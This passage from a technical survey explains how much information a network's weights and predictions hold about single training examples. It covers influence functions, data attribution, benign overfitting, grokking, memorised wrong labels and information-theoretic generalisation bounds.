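Comparing two examples is more informative than the absolute values. If we add x = (1, 0) with label 1.2 instead of the example above, the model can't fit both labels and settles at w = (1.1, 0). If the first feature has a mean square of 1 in new inputs, this example adds 0.005 nats to the predictions, exactly as much as the example above. It also adds 0.005 nats to the weights, a ten-thousandth of what the other example added.

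Equal noise on all weights is one choice of Σ. Harutyunyan and colleagues also propose using the spread of the weights around the minimum that stochastic gradient descent would produce. In the simplest case, where the gradient noise is equal in all directions, this spread is proportional to H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the training loss. The score is then proportional to ΔᵀHΔ, which Cook suggested in 1977 as a measure of a data point's importance in linear regression. In the two-feature model, H has the entries 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. With Σ = H⁻¹, the example at (0, 0.1) therefore adds half a nat to the weights, instead of the 50 it adds with equal noise. That is still a hundred times its functional score, because the second feature was 0.1 in training and is typically around 0.01 in new inputs.

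### Scores without retraining

Retraining a network once for every example is expensive, so Harutyunyan and colleagues replace the network with a linearised one:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)ᵀ(w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the starting point of training, and f₀ and ∇f₀ are the output there and its gradient with respect to the weights. The linearised network can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so training with squared error has an exact solution. The solution needs only a matrix Θ, the neural tangent kernel, whose entries are the products ∇f₀(xⱼ)ᵀ∇f₀(xₖ). Each entry indicates how strongly a training step on one example changes the output on another. After complete training, with X the training inputs and Y their labels,

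f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)·Θ⁻¹·(Y − f₀(X))

and for training that stops early there is a similar formula with one more factor. To leave an example out, one deletes its row and column from Θ. In the two-feature model, Θ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and Θ(x, X) for the query (0, 1) is (0, 0.1), so the formula gives 0.1·100 = 10. Without the second example it gives 0, as it should.

The matrix has a row for every output on every training example, so it limits the size of the dataset more than the size of the network. Most experiments used about 1,000 training examples. Computing the gradient products from 2,000 randomly chosen weights in each layer saved memory.

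How well does a linearised network stand in for a real one? Harutyunyan and colleagues retrained real networks without each example in turn and measured the squared change in the weights and in the predictions. They then correlated these changes with the estimates from linearisation and from influence functions, an older method that also avoids retraining. The tasks were telling handwritten fours from nines in the MNIST dataset, and cats from dogs in photographs. These are the correlations without regularisation:

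| Network | Weights, linearised | Predictions, linearised | Weights, influence functions | Predictions, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 1,024 units | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.935 | 0.920 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network from scratch | 0.193 | 0.033 | 0.319 | 0.647 |
| The same network, pretrained on letters | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| Cats and dogs, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.675 | 0.530 |
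| Cats and dogs, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.968 | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.715 |

Linearisation works if the weights stay close to their starting values during training. This is roughly true of very wide networks and pretrained ones, but not of a small convolutional network trained from scratch, for which the estimated change in predictions was nearly useless. A strong penalty on moving away from the starting values should help, and often did. But even with the penalty, the small network's correlations were only −0.012 for weights and 0.070 for predictions. For ResNet-50, the penalty lowered the correlation for predictions to 0.519, while the correlation for weights was still 0.816.

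Each figure in the table compares an estimate with retraining, either for the weights or for the predictions. Harutyunyan and colleagues write that the weight and functional scores have "a qualitatively different behavior", but neither the main text nor the appendix compares them for the same examples. The difference is clear from the formulas and from cases like the two-feature model. These experiments don't show how often a real network has examples with a large weight score and a tiny functional score.

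### Which examples score high

All the applications use the functional score, because the linearised formula gives predictions without heavy computation on the weights. In each task, most examples scored low. The lowest-scoring images looked typical and easy, and the highest-scoring ones looked unusual or hard to classify.

One test replaced 10 percent of the labels at random. To fit a wrong label, a network must learn something specific to that example, because the rest of the data support a different label. The mislabelled examples scored much higher on average in datasets of digits, pets and diseased cassava plants. Since the score measures changes in predictions, the wrong labels must also have affected predictions on new inputs. However, a score that is high relative to other examples may still reflect a small absolute change, and under some conditions networks fit wrong labels almost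 harmlessly.

Rare examples also scored higher. One dataset of pets and deer had 4,000 dogs and only 200 cats, with no labels to tell the dogs from the cats. The cats scored higher than the dogs. In another dataset, half the training digits came from MNIST and half from photographs of house numbers. The house numbers vary much more than the MNIST digits, and they scored far higher.

Another experiment removed the lowest-scoring digits from the training set and trained a network on the rest. This barely reduced test accuracy at first, whereas removing the highest-scoring digits reduced it most. Recomputing the scores after every 5 percent removed helped. But once more than 80 percent had been removed, a network trained on the few highest-scoring digits did worse than one trained on the few lowest-scoring ones. Some of the highest-scoring digits were outliers, and a classifier also needs typical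 examples.

This reversal occurs because the scores count only unique information, which no other example in the training set supplies. If we add a second copy of x = (0, 0.1) with label 1 to the two-feature model's training set, removing either copy leaves w = (1, 10), so each copy scores zero in weights and in predictions, although removing both would move the weights by 50 nats. A low score therefore means only that the weights would hold about as much about an example without it; they may still hold a lot about it. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest averaging the score over random subsets of the data, so that an example's score also reflects subsets without its near-duplicates. The definition also applies to groups of examples.

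The scores also depend on the training procedure. For the cats and dogs, functional scores had a correlation of about 0.36 when only the random starting weights of the final layer changed, and about 0.45 between two quite different pretrained architectures. In the two-feature model, the length of training matters. With a step size of 1, the distance between w₂ and 10 shrinks by 1 percent per step, so after 100 steps w₂ is only 6.3 and the example's sample information is 20 nats instead of 50.

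### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the same effect with a derivative instead of a second training run. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017, borrowing them from robust statistics. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the calculation in two steps. The first step estimates the change in the network's weights. Giving an example z a little extra weight ε in the average training loss moves the minimum by approximately −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the curvature of the average loss. Removing z from a set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n. The second step multiplies this estimated change by the gradient of the loss on a test input to estimate the change in that loss.

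The first step estimates the example's effect on the weights, and the second converts this into an estimate of its effect on the predictions. Harutyunyan and colleagues used both steps for the table above, but they object that the derivation assumes training has reached a minimum, which it usually hasn't. They also found linearisation about 30 times faster.

Another difficulty is that a derivative describes small changes, and removing an example completely isn't always a small change. At w = (1, 10), the two-feature model fits the example at (0, 0.1) perfectly, so ∇ℓ is zero and the influence function predicts no change. This is correct as long as the example keeps some weight in the loss. With half its usual weight, or a thousandth, training still eventually reaches w₂ = 10. But removing the example sets its weight to exactly zero, and then w₂ stays at 0.

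Even an exact derivative through the whole training run has this problem. After 100 steps, when w₂ is 6.3, the derivative predicts that removing the example would lower w₂ by 3.7. After 1,000 steps, w₂ is almost 10 and the predicted change is 0.004. The error is usually less extreme in practice, because real datasets contain many overlapping examples and training often stops well short of a perfect fit. But it is largest for examples that the network has each fitted with a separate weight.

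### Data attribution since 2025

Data attribution is the study of how a model would differ if its training data had been different. Its predictions have improved a great deal since 2025. Most of this work measures influence on the model's outputs, typically the loss on a test input.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the loss on a test input with respect to the weight given to each training example. The method fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so that the derivative applies to one specific model, and works backward through every training step. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1 percent of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the true losses with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow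 instructions, it was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. Predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed grew towards 20 percent. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight does not change the derivative abruptly, and standard training procedures sometimes need to be modified to meet this requirement.

Every test input needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes reducing this computation by treating the scores as a large matrix, with test inputs along one side and training examples along the other, and estimating the matrix from a limited number of matrix-vector products.

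Outputs get so much attention partly because one backward pass gives the influence of every training example on a single number. That number could be a weight, but a million weights would take a million passes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead carries the derivative forward alongside training. This gives the effect of one chosen example on all the weights, and the compute required grows only in proportion to the length of training.

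They mainly study what happens when the seed is not fixed. Training then amounts to drawing a model from a distribution, and removing an example changes the distributions of the weights and outputs. In one small regression, removing a certain training point hardly moved the average prediction at a test input but made the predictions vary far more between runs, which a comparison of averages would have missed. Removing a single example from a large dataset usually changes the distribution so little that it takes many runs to see any difference, which may partly explain why scores from different starting weights agree so poorly.

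Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that if training settles at a minimum under certain conditions, the effect of an example on the weights approaches the influence function plus a second part, which lies in the null space of the curvature matrix. The influence function omits this second part, which may never converge and generally depends on the path that training took. In a regression that predicts the strength of concrete, the measured outputs hardly depended on the second part, so ignoring it did little harm to predictions of those outputs. But the omission is serious when measuring information in the weights. In the model a·b·x, the position of the weights along the curve ab = 6 is a trace of this kind, as is anything stored in a weight that the training inputs never use.

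In practice, errors also come from estimating the change in the weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, leave an example out of a single training step and predict how the loss on a validation example will change. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but nearly all modern models use AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and adapts the step size for each weight. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the predicted changes and those measured by retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 for the language model GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, both at the lowest learning rate they tried. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the corrected method reached only 0.28 for Llama. For a small MNIST network, almost all of the remaining error came from the estimated change in the weights, and very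 little from the step from weights to loss. Each training step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, so the estimate is worst for examples used early in a long run.

Exact derivatives also become a problem in long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) trained language models of 86 and 152 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and reported that MAGIC's numbers overflow over thousands of pretraining steps. Even for versions that stay finite, checking whether they predict the effect of removing data requires retraining the model. Ilyas and Engstrom's high correlations for language models come from fine-tuning and may not carry over to pretraining.

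Methods that need less computation often disagree about which examples matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven fine-tuned language models. Some methods compare gradients, some the model's internal states, and some the output of a separate text-embedding model, while others count shared words. Agreement was moderate within each of these families and low between them. Methods that agree may still be inaccurate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

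A few recent methods can measure influence on something other than outputs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) defines influence on any quantity computed from the weights, so the user can choose either weights or outputs. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept.

Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) propose the closest successor to the weight score in *Laplace Sample Information*. They argue that linearisation makes models perform worse and scales poorly to large datasets, so they return to retraining without each example. To reduce computation, they retrain only a small classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network, which is at least a thousand times faster. They report that the resulting ranking of examples carries over well to larger models. Their score picks out mislabelled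 and atypical examples, as does the functional score of Harutyunyan and colleagues.

Kaiser and colleagues set the noise from the curvature of the loss, separately for the runs with and without the example, and compute the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. The score therefore counts changes both in a weight and in how precisely the data determine it. Without regularisation, the score would be infinite for the example at (0, 0.1), since nothing else in the data determines w₂. With a weight-decay penalty of ½·0.01·‖w‖², the example moves w₂ from 0 to 5 and halves its variance from 100 to 50, which gives 0.22 nats. For the same move, unit noise on the weights would give 12.5 nats, and unit noise on the predictions about 0.001. A weight-space score can thus be much closer to the functional one if its noise follows the curvature, because it then discounts most of the change the example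 makes to a weight that the rest of the data don't determine.

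## Networks that memorise wrong labels and still predict well

Mislabelled examples score higher than most, but a network can store a great many wrong labels and still predict well on new inputs.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on random labels. The networks reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 with the same training settings as for true labels, and training took only a little longer. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels. A label drawn at random from ten classes carries 3.3 bits of information, so a network that fits all 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels stores at least 166,000 bits about them in its weights.

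The result was a problem for the theory of the time, which explained good predictions on new data by limits on what a network could fit. These networks could apparently fit anything. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching the 90 percent expected from guessing when all the labels were random. With partly random labels, the networks memorised the wrong labels but still learned patterns from the true ones that helped them predict new images.

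Anyone who has the training images can recover the wrong labels by running the network on those images. It is harder to tell how much the stored labels affect the network's outputs on other images.

### Noise in many weak directions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a perfect fit to noisy labels does little harm in a linear model. Each label is y = xᵀθ* plus noise of variance σ². There are n examples and more weights than examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Among these, they study the one with the smallest norm,

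θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where each row of X is a training input. Gradient descent from zero ends at the same setting. The excess risk is the mean squared error of θ̂ on new inputs minus that of θ*.

The result depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along their main directions. Bartlett and colleagues set aside the k strongest directions and define two effective ranks for the rest:

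r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. Otherwise both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. If k* is small compared with n, and r₀ is smaller than n, the excess risk is with high probability at most about

‖θ*‖²·λ₁·√(r₀/n) + σ²·(k*/n + n/R_k*)

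leaving out constants and a factor for the required probability. The first term bounds the error from distorting the true signal, and the second the error from fitting the noise. A matching lower bound shows that the noise term is right up to constants.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 examples, each with one strong feature of variance 1 and 10,000 weak features of variance 0.0001, and the label noise has variance 1. Each input's weak features form a vector of length about 1, and the vectors of different inputs are almost at right angles, with inner products of around 0.01 in size. The model can therefore store the error in a label by adding a multiple of that example's weak-feature vector to its weak weights. This changes the prediction on the training input by the whole error, but changes the prediction on a new input by only about 1 percent of it, with a random sign. Over 100 examples,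 these changes add up to about 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.01, or n/R₁ = 100/10,000. The noise also affects the strong feature's weight, as in ordinary regression, which adds k*/n = 1/100. In total, label noise of variance 1 causes a mean squared error of about 0.02 on new inputs.

The measures for single training examples show the same gap. If we change one label by 1 and retrain, the weights move by a distance of about 1, which corresponds to 0.5 nats with unit noise on the weights. Predictions on new inputs change by a mean square of about 0.0002, or 0.0001 nats with unit noise on the output. We can still recover the stored error with a single query. If we set the strong feature to zero and copy the weak features from a training example, the network outputs that example's label minus the strong feature's prediction, which is nearly equal to the error.

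### When the noise does harm

There must be enough weak directions for the noise to spread over. If the 10,000 weak features are replaced by 200 with the same total variance, the vectors of different inputs overlap much more, and the error on new inputs is about 1, as large as the noise in the labels. Bartlett and colleagues point out that when there are as many equally strong directions as examples, the excess risk does not shrink as both grow.

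The total variance of the weak directions must also be small. If each of the 10,000 features had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, together they would also fit half of the signal, and the strong weight would reach only half its true value. These two requirements conflict if the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. The variances must then shrink just fast enough for their sum to be finite, which is a narrow condition. Both requirements are much easier to meet in a finite space with many more dimensions than examples. This assumes that the true relation is linear. When it isn't, *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that the minimum-norm fit generally doesn't approach the best linear predictor.

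Even under the right conditions, the noise is harmless only for new inputs that resemble the training inputs. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, multiply the variance of new inputs by α in the strong directions and by β in the weak ones. The error from the noise then becomes roughly

σ²·(α·k/n + β·n/R_k)

where k is the number of strong directions. In the example, new inputs with weak features ten times as large have β = 100, and the error rises from 0.02 to about 1. Mallinar and colleagues tested the idea with linear models on CIFAR-10 images. Blurring the test images removes variance, and it made the predictions more accurate than on the original images. Adding pixel noise increases the variance in the weak directions, and accuracy fell.

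Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* that the total variance of the new inputs in the weak directions matters, not how it is spread among them. In the example, if all the weak variance of a new input, 1 in total, were in a single weak feature, the expected error would still be 0.01, because the square of each weak weight is about 0.01 on average. If the total is larger than in training, the excess risk may shrink only as 1/√n instead of 1/n. Principal component regression, which drops the weak directions, keeps the faster rate as long as the signal lies mainly in the strong ones.

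Bartlett and colleagues leave the extension to deep networks as an open problem, and experiments by Mallinar and colleagues suggest it will not be simple. Small ReLU networks followed the linear pattern when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, however wide the hidden layers were. When the examples outnumbered the dimensions, as they do in CIFAR-10, even the shift that should have improved predictions made them worse. So having many more weights than examples is not enough to make a network behave like the linear model.

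### Wrong sums

Researchers can see both the rule and the memorised exceptions in the weights of networks trained on modular arithmetic. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. They used half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training and replaced the labels of 35 percent of these, about 1,650 pairs, with random numbers. The network had one hidden layer of 500 units that squared their inputs. Without regularisation, it reached nearly 100 percent accuracy both on the training labels, including the wrong ones, and on the true sums of the pairs left out of training.

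The rule has a known solution. A unit's incoming weights for the first number, m, and the second number, n, follow cosine waves of the same frequency. Squaring the sum of the two waves produces several terms, including a wave in m + n. The unit's outgoing weights follow a matching wave, which turns this term into a score that is highest for the correct sum. The other terms have random phases and cancel out over many units.

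To find out which units do this, Doshi and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each unit's weights and measured how strongly a single frequency dominated. The units fell into two groups, one strongly periodic and one not. When they removed the least periodic units first, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels but stayed accurate on new pairs. When they removed the most periodic units first, accuracy on new pairs fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. So in this network, the units that stored the exceptions were largely separate from those that computed the rule. With far more wrong labels or much less data, the networks memorised the whole training set and did no better than chance on new pairs.

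In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with ReLU units to add modulo 113, with up to 80 percent of the labels wrong. At the highest noise levels, the memorised labels badly distorted the outputs on new pairs. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights, the network added new pairs almost perfectly. The weights therefore contained the rule, although the ordinary outputs on new pairs mostly did not show it. Removing whole units helped much less, because the same units contribute to both the rule and the memorised labels.

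A network with periodic weights can add only if the phases of each unit's three waves match. The filter leaves the phases as training set them, and Liu and Lu found that they matched in a network trained with 30 percent wrong labels. This suggests that training, rather than the analyst, supplied the rule, although the filter works only if the analyst already knows that the solution is periodic.

### Memorisation that fades

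Networks trained on arithmetic can also memorise correct answers and later predict without relying on them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small networks could fit their training data completely, remain at chance on new inputs, and much later predict those perfectly too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a small transformer learns for modular addition and followed it through training. The network first memorised the training data. The algorithm then formed gradually in its weights, and the memorising parts disappeared later.

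Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. The general solution gives the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Once it works, it also gets the training examples right, so the training error does little to maintain the weights that store memorised answers. A weight that loses 0.1 percent per step and isn't restored halves in about 700 steps. If this account is right, a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising when it continues training on a much smaller dataset, which it can memorise with small weights. Varma and colleagues found that it does, and accuracy on new inputs often fell to nearly zero.

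Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured when networks shift from memorizing to generalizing in 384 training configurations. The overall size of the weights fell steadily during the transition. In the fitted formula, doubling the weight decay shortens the delay before generalization by about a third, and doubling the data shortens it by about three quarters. The formula explains only 73 percent of the variation. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) cites reports that this delayed generalization, known as grokking, also occurs in large transformers.

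Wrong labels are harder to forget, because the rule contradicts them and forgetting them raises the training error. With enough weight decay, the networks of Doshi and colleagues still forgot them. The networks first learned the rule while fitting all the training labels, and then their accuracy on those labels fell suddenly from 100 percent to 65 percent. For the pairs with wrong labels, they now returned the true sums, which they had never seen. Nearly all the non-periodic units had become periodic, so the weights had probably also lost most of the information about the wrong labels, although a test for periodicity could easily miss a faint trace.

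Longer training doesn't always make a network rely more on the rule. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose accuracy on new inputs drops substantially long after grokking.

### Image classifiers and language models

In ordinary image classifiers, fitting wrong labels usually lowers accuracy. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that ResNet-18 eventually fits nearly all the CIFAR-10 training labels however many are wrong, and that its accuracy on clean test images falls as the share of wrong labels grows. The network still predicts far better than chance, but this is not benign overfitting in the strict sense, in which the harm shrinks towards zero.

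*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measures memorisation in function space, as the mutual information between a network's predictions and the noisy labels, given the true classes. In 89 training runs on handwritten digits, this mutual information rose on the training images as the network memorised their labels, and stayed near zero on new images. Baygorrea and Gomes drew the noisy labels for the new images after training, so the network could not have learned them. The near-zero result therefore doesn't test whether memorising the training labels changes predictions on new images.

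Test accuracy does not measure how much information a network's outputs carry about the true class. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every training label with a wrong one, test accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The network had in effect learned to avoid the true class, so its outputs still carried information about it.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how small language models store exceptions in *Reason to Rote*. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which were labelled with wrong answers. The model first learned to add, and for a while it gave correct answers even to the sums with wrong labels. It then memorised the wrong labels but still added new numbers almost perfectly.

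The correct answers were still in the model. Du and colleagues applied its final output step to the activations of earlier layers. Just before the last layer, this produced the correct first digit for about half of the memorised questions and the memorised wrong digit for only a tenth. After the last layer, the model gave the wrong digit almost every time. In one case, the most influential hidden unit had an activation of 2.07 on a question before memorisation and 0.18 afterwards, but its responses to other sums followed much the same pattern as before. Restoring the activations from before memorisation, one layer at a time, removed much of the memorisation and hardly affected the model's answers to new sums.

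So these models compute the right answer and then alter it for particular inputs, whereas the networks of Doshi and colleagues largely kept their exceptions in separate units. A second task had questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require finding the mentor first. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the model also became worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, although it could in principle have stored these without using the mentor. Du and colleagues expect predictions on new inputs to collapse if the share of wrong labels is high enough.

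Most of the evidence from larger language models concerns memorised text, not wrong labels. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia models can continue word for word. At many points in training, they simulated a training step and compared its direction with the one that would help the model predict a given passage. Steps on other text on average neither helped nor hurt memorised passages that occur at most five times in the training data, but tended to undo the memorisation of passages that occur more often. This would explain why the more frequent passages need repetition.

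The rare passages thus seem to be stored in weight directions that training on other text hardly changes, much like the noise in the weak directions of the linear model. If so, storing them should also have little effect on predictions for other text, because, apart from the optimiser's rescaling, the overlap between two gradients is the same whichever text the model trains on. But training on other text had just as little effect on rare passages that the models did not memorise, so this cannot be what decides whether a passage is memorised. The difference was that training on the memorised passages moved the weights in a direction that improved predictions of those passages more. Eichin and colleagues could remove memorisation by changing a small set of weights, mostly in the lower layers. Earlier work, as described in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), found that memorised paragraphs depend on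 many triggers in the text and are deeply entangled with general language ability, which gives less reason to expect a clean separation between the two.

### Rare examples that help

Memorising a label can also improve predictions. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calls a label memorised if the model predicts it after training on the example but would be unlikely to predict it if the example were left out. He argues that memorisation may be necessary for nearly optimal accuracy when the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of input that are each very rare.

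Suppose that a tenth of all images belong to 10,000 equally common rare kinds, that the training set has one example of each, and that one in ten of these examples is mislabelled. A network that memorises these labels and applies each one to new images of the same kind correctly labels nine in ten rare images, or 9 percent of all images, where it might otherwise have to guess. It gets the remaining rare images, 1 percent of all images, wrong. During training, the network cannot distinguish a rare example from a mislabelled one. *SoK* (2023) notes that an example's effect on the network's prediction for that same example doesn't distinguish them either, and that this requires checking whether the example helps the network predict other inputs.

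Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether memorisation helps prediction by estimating how each training example affects accuracy on each test example. The networks memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but also images that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features that a network has only seen separately. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising can make predictions worse when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

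An average over all new inputs can easily hide an effect confined to a few of them. In the example, each rare kind makes up one image in 100,000. If memorising the label of one rare kind changes the output by 1 on images of that kind and nowhere else, the functional sample information with unit noise is 0.000005 nats averaged over all images, but half a nat on images of that kind alone. A memorised wrong label can likewise spoil predictions for the few inputs that resemble the mislabelled example while hardly changing average accuracy.

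## Telling which examples were used in training, from the weights or from the outputs

A memorised label may not visibly change a network's average accuracy, but it can still show clearly when one queries the network on that training example. One can test for this by drawing n pairs of examples, all independently from the same distribution, flipping a fair coin for each pair, and training the network on the examples the coins pick. An observer who knows all 2n examples, but not the coin flips, then tries to identify which example of each pair the network trained on. If the network holds no trace of its training data, the observer can only guess. An observer who gets every pair right has learned n bits, one for each coin flip.

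The observer may have the weights or only the outputs, so the test can measure information in either. It is also relevant to the older question of how far a model's error on new inputs exceeds its error on the training examples, a difference called the generalisation gap.

### Information in the weights and the gap

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound the gap by the information that the weights W hold about the training set D. For a loss between 0 and 1 and information in nats,

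expected gap ≤ √( I(D; W) / (2n) )

With 1,000 examples and 20 nats in the weights, for instance, the gap is at most 0.1.

The proof compares the training set with a fresh dataset that had no influence on the weights. On the fresh dataset, the average loss is the same as on new inputs, apart from chance. The training set differs only because the weights depend on it, and I(D; W) is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of data and weights, P, and a distribution Q in which the two are independent. For any quantity g and any positive λ,

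λ·E_P[g] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(λg)]

where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. If g averages zero under Q and varies no more widely than a Gaussian of width s, the last term is at most λ²s²/2. The best choice of λ then gives E_P[g] ≤ s·√(2·KL). A loss between 0 and 1 counts as having width ½, and averaging over n independent examples divides the width by √n, so s = 1/(2√n), which gives the bound.

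The trouble is that I(D; W) is often infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so weights from which one can read off a single training example exactly already hold infinite information. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, point out that this happens even to a procedure that merely outputs the mean of Gaussian data. Their remedy is the test with pairs, in which one example can never count for more than one bit. They call the information that the weights hold about the coins, given all 2n examples, the conditional mutual information, or CMI, and prove that

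expected gap ≤ √( 2·CMI / n )

As before, we subtract the loss on the used example from the loss on the unused one in each pair. If someone flipped new coins after training, these differences would be positive as often as negative, so they would average zero. Each lies between −1 and 1, so their average has width s = 1/√n.

If the weights reveal every coin, CMI is n·log 2 and the bound is 1.18, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the weights reveal less than about 0.72 bits per pair. Some learning rules have a much lower CMI. The VC dimension of a set of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that for any set with VC dimension d, some rule that minimises the training error has a CMI of at most d·log n + 2 nats. With d = 1 and 10,000 examples, that gives a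 bound of about 0.05. They also note that this does not hold for every rule that minimises the training error, because a rule that can choose among several equally good classifiers could use the choice to encode extra data.

### One weight with room for the whole training set

The problem arises even in a classifier with a single weight w, which answers "yes" to numbers above w and "no" to all others. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true threshold is 0.5, and there are 100 training examples. The gap between the largest "no" example and the smallest "yes" example is typically about 0.02, and any w in that gap fits the training data perfectly. A learning rule might set w to 0.502 and then encode the whole training set in the digits from the tenth decimal place on. Those digits move the threshold by less than a billionth.

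This classifier gets every training example right and 0.2 percent of new inputs wrong, so the gap is 0.002. But an observer who has w can recover the training examples and work out how all 100 coins landed, so CMI is 100 bits and the bound is 1.18. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) use such a classifier in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* to show that every bound based on the weights can fail in this way.

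Nobody trains classifiers like this on purpose, but ordinary training with a fixed random seed has much the same effect, because each set of coin flips almost certainly produces slightly different weights. CMI is then at or near its maximum, however well the network predicts.

### Information in the predictions

The argument for pairs used the weights only to work out the losses on the 2n examples, and the predictions are enough for that. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore replace the weights with F, the list of the network's predictions on all 2n examples. The information that F holds about the coins is the functional conditional mutual information, or f-CMI, and the same steps give

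expected gap ≤ √( 2·f-CMI / n )

Since one can compute F from the weights, f-CMI is never larger than CMI, by the data-processing inequality.

In the threshold example, the threshold can fall in only 201 places among the 200 numbers in the pairs, so there are at most 201 possible lists of predictions. The predictions can therefore hold at most log 201 = 5.3 nats, whatever the rule stores in the threshold's later digits, and the bound is 0.33. With 10,000 pairs, the bound is 0.045. More generally, Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that for VC dimension d, f-CMI is at most about d·log(2en/d) when n is large compared with d. This limit applies to every learning rule, including those that hide data in their weights.

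F has to include predictions on both the used and the unused examples. Consider a network that memorises its training images and answers "cat" to any other image. With ten equally common classes, it gets every training image right and 90 percent of new images wrong, so the gap between its error rates is 0.9. But it answers "cat" to every unused image whatever the coins were, so those predictions hold no information about the coins. A model's outputs on new inputs may therefore reveal nothing about its training set, even if the model has only memorised that set. Predictions on the used examples alone can reveal too much. If the network fits its training data, these predictions match the examples' labels, so they reveal the coin for every pair whose two examples have different labels, even if the network would have predicted the same labels without training on those examples.

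The bound has a second form, which takes one pair at a time:

expected gap ≤ average over pairs of √( 2·I(two predictions; one coin) )

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that this form is at least as tight as the other. It is also much easier to estimate because it involves only two predictions and one coin flip, while the information in millions of weights is practically impossible to measure.

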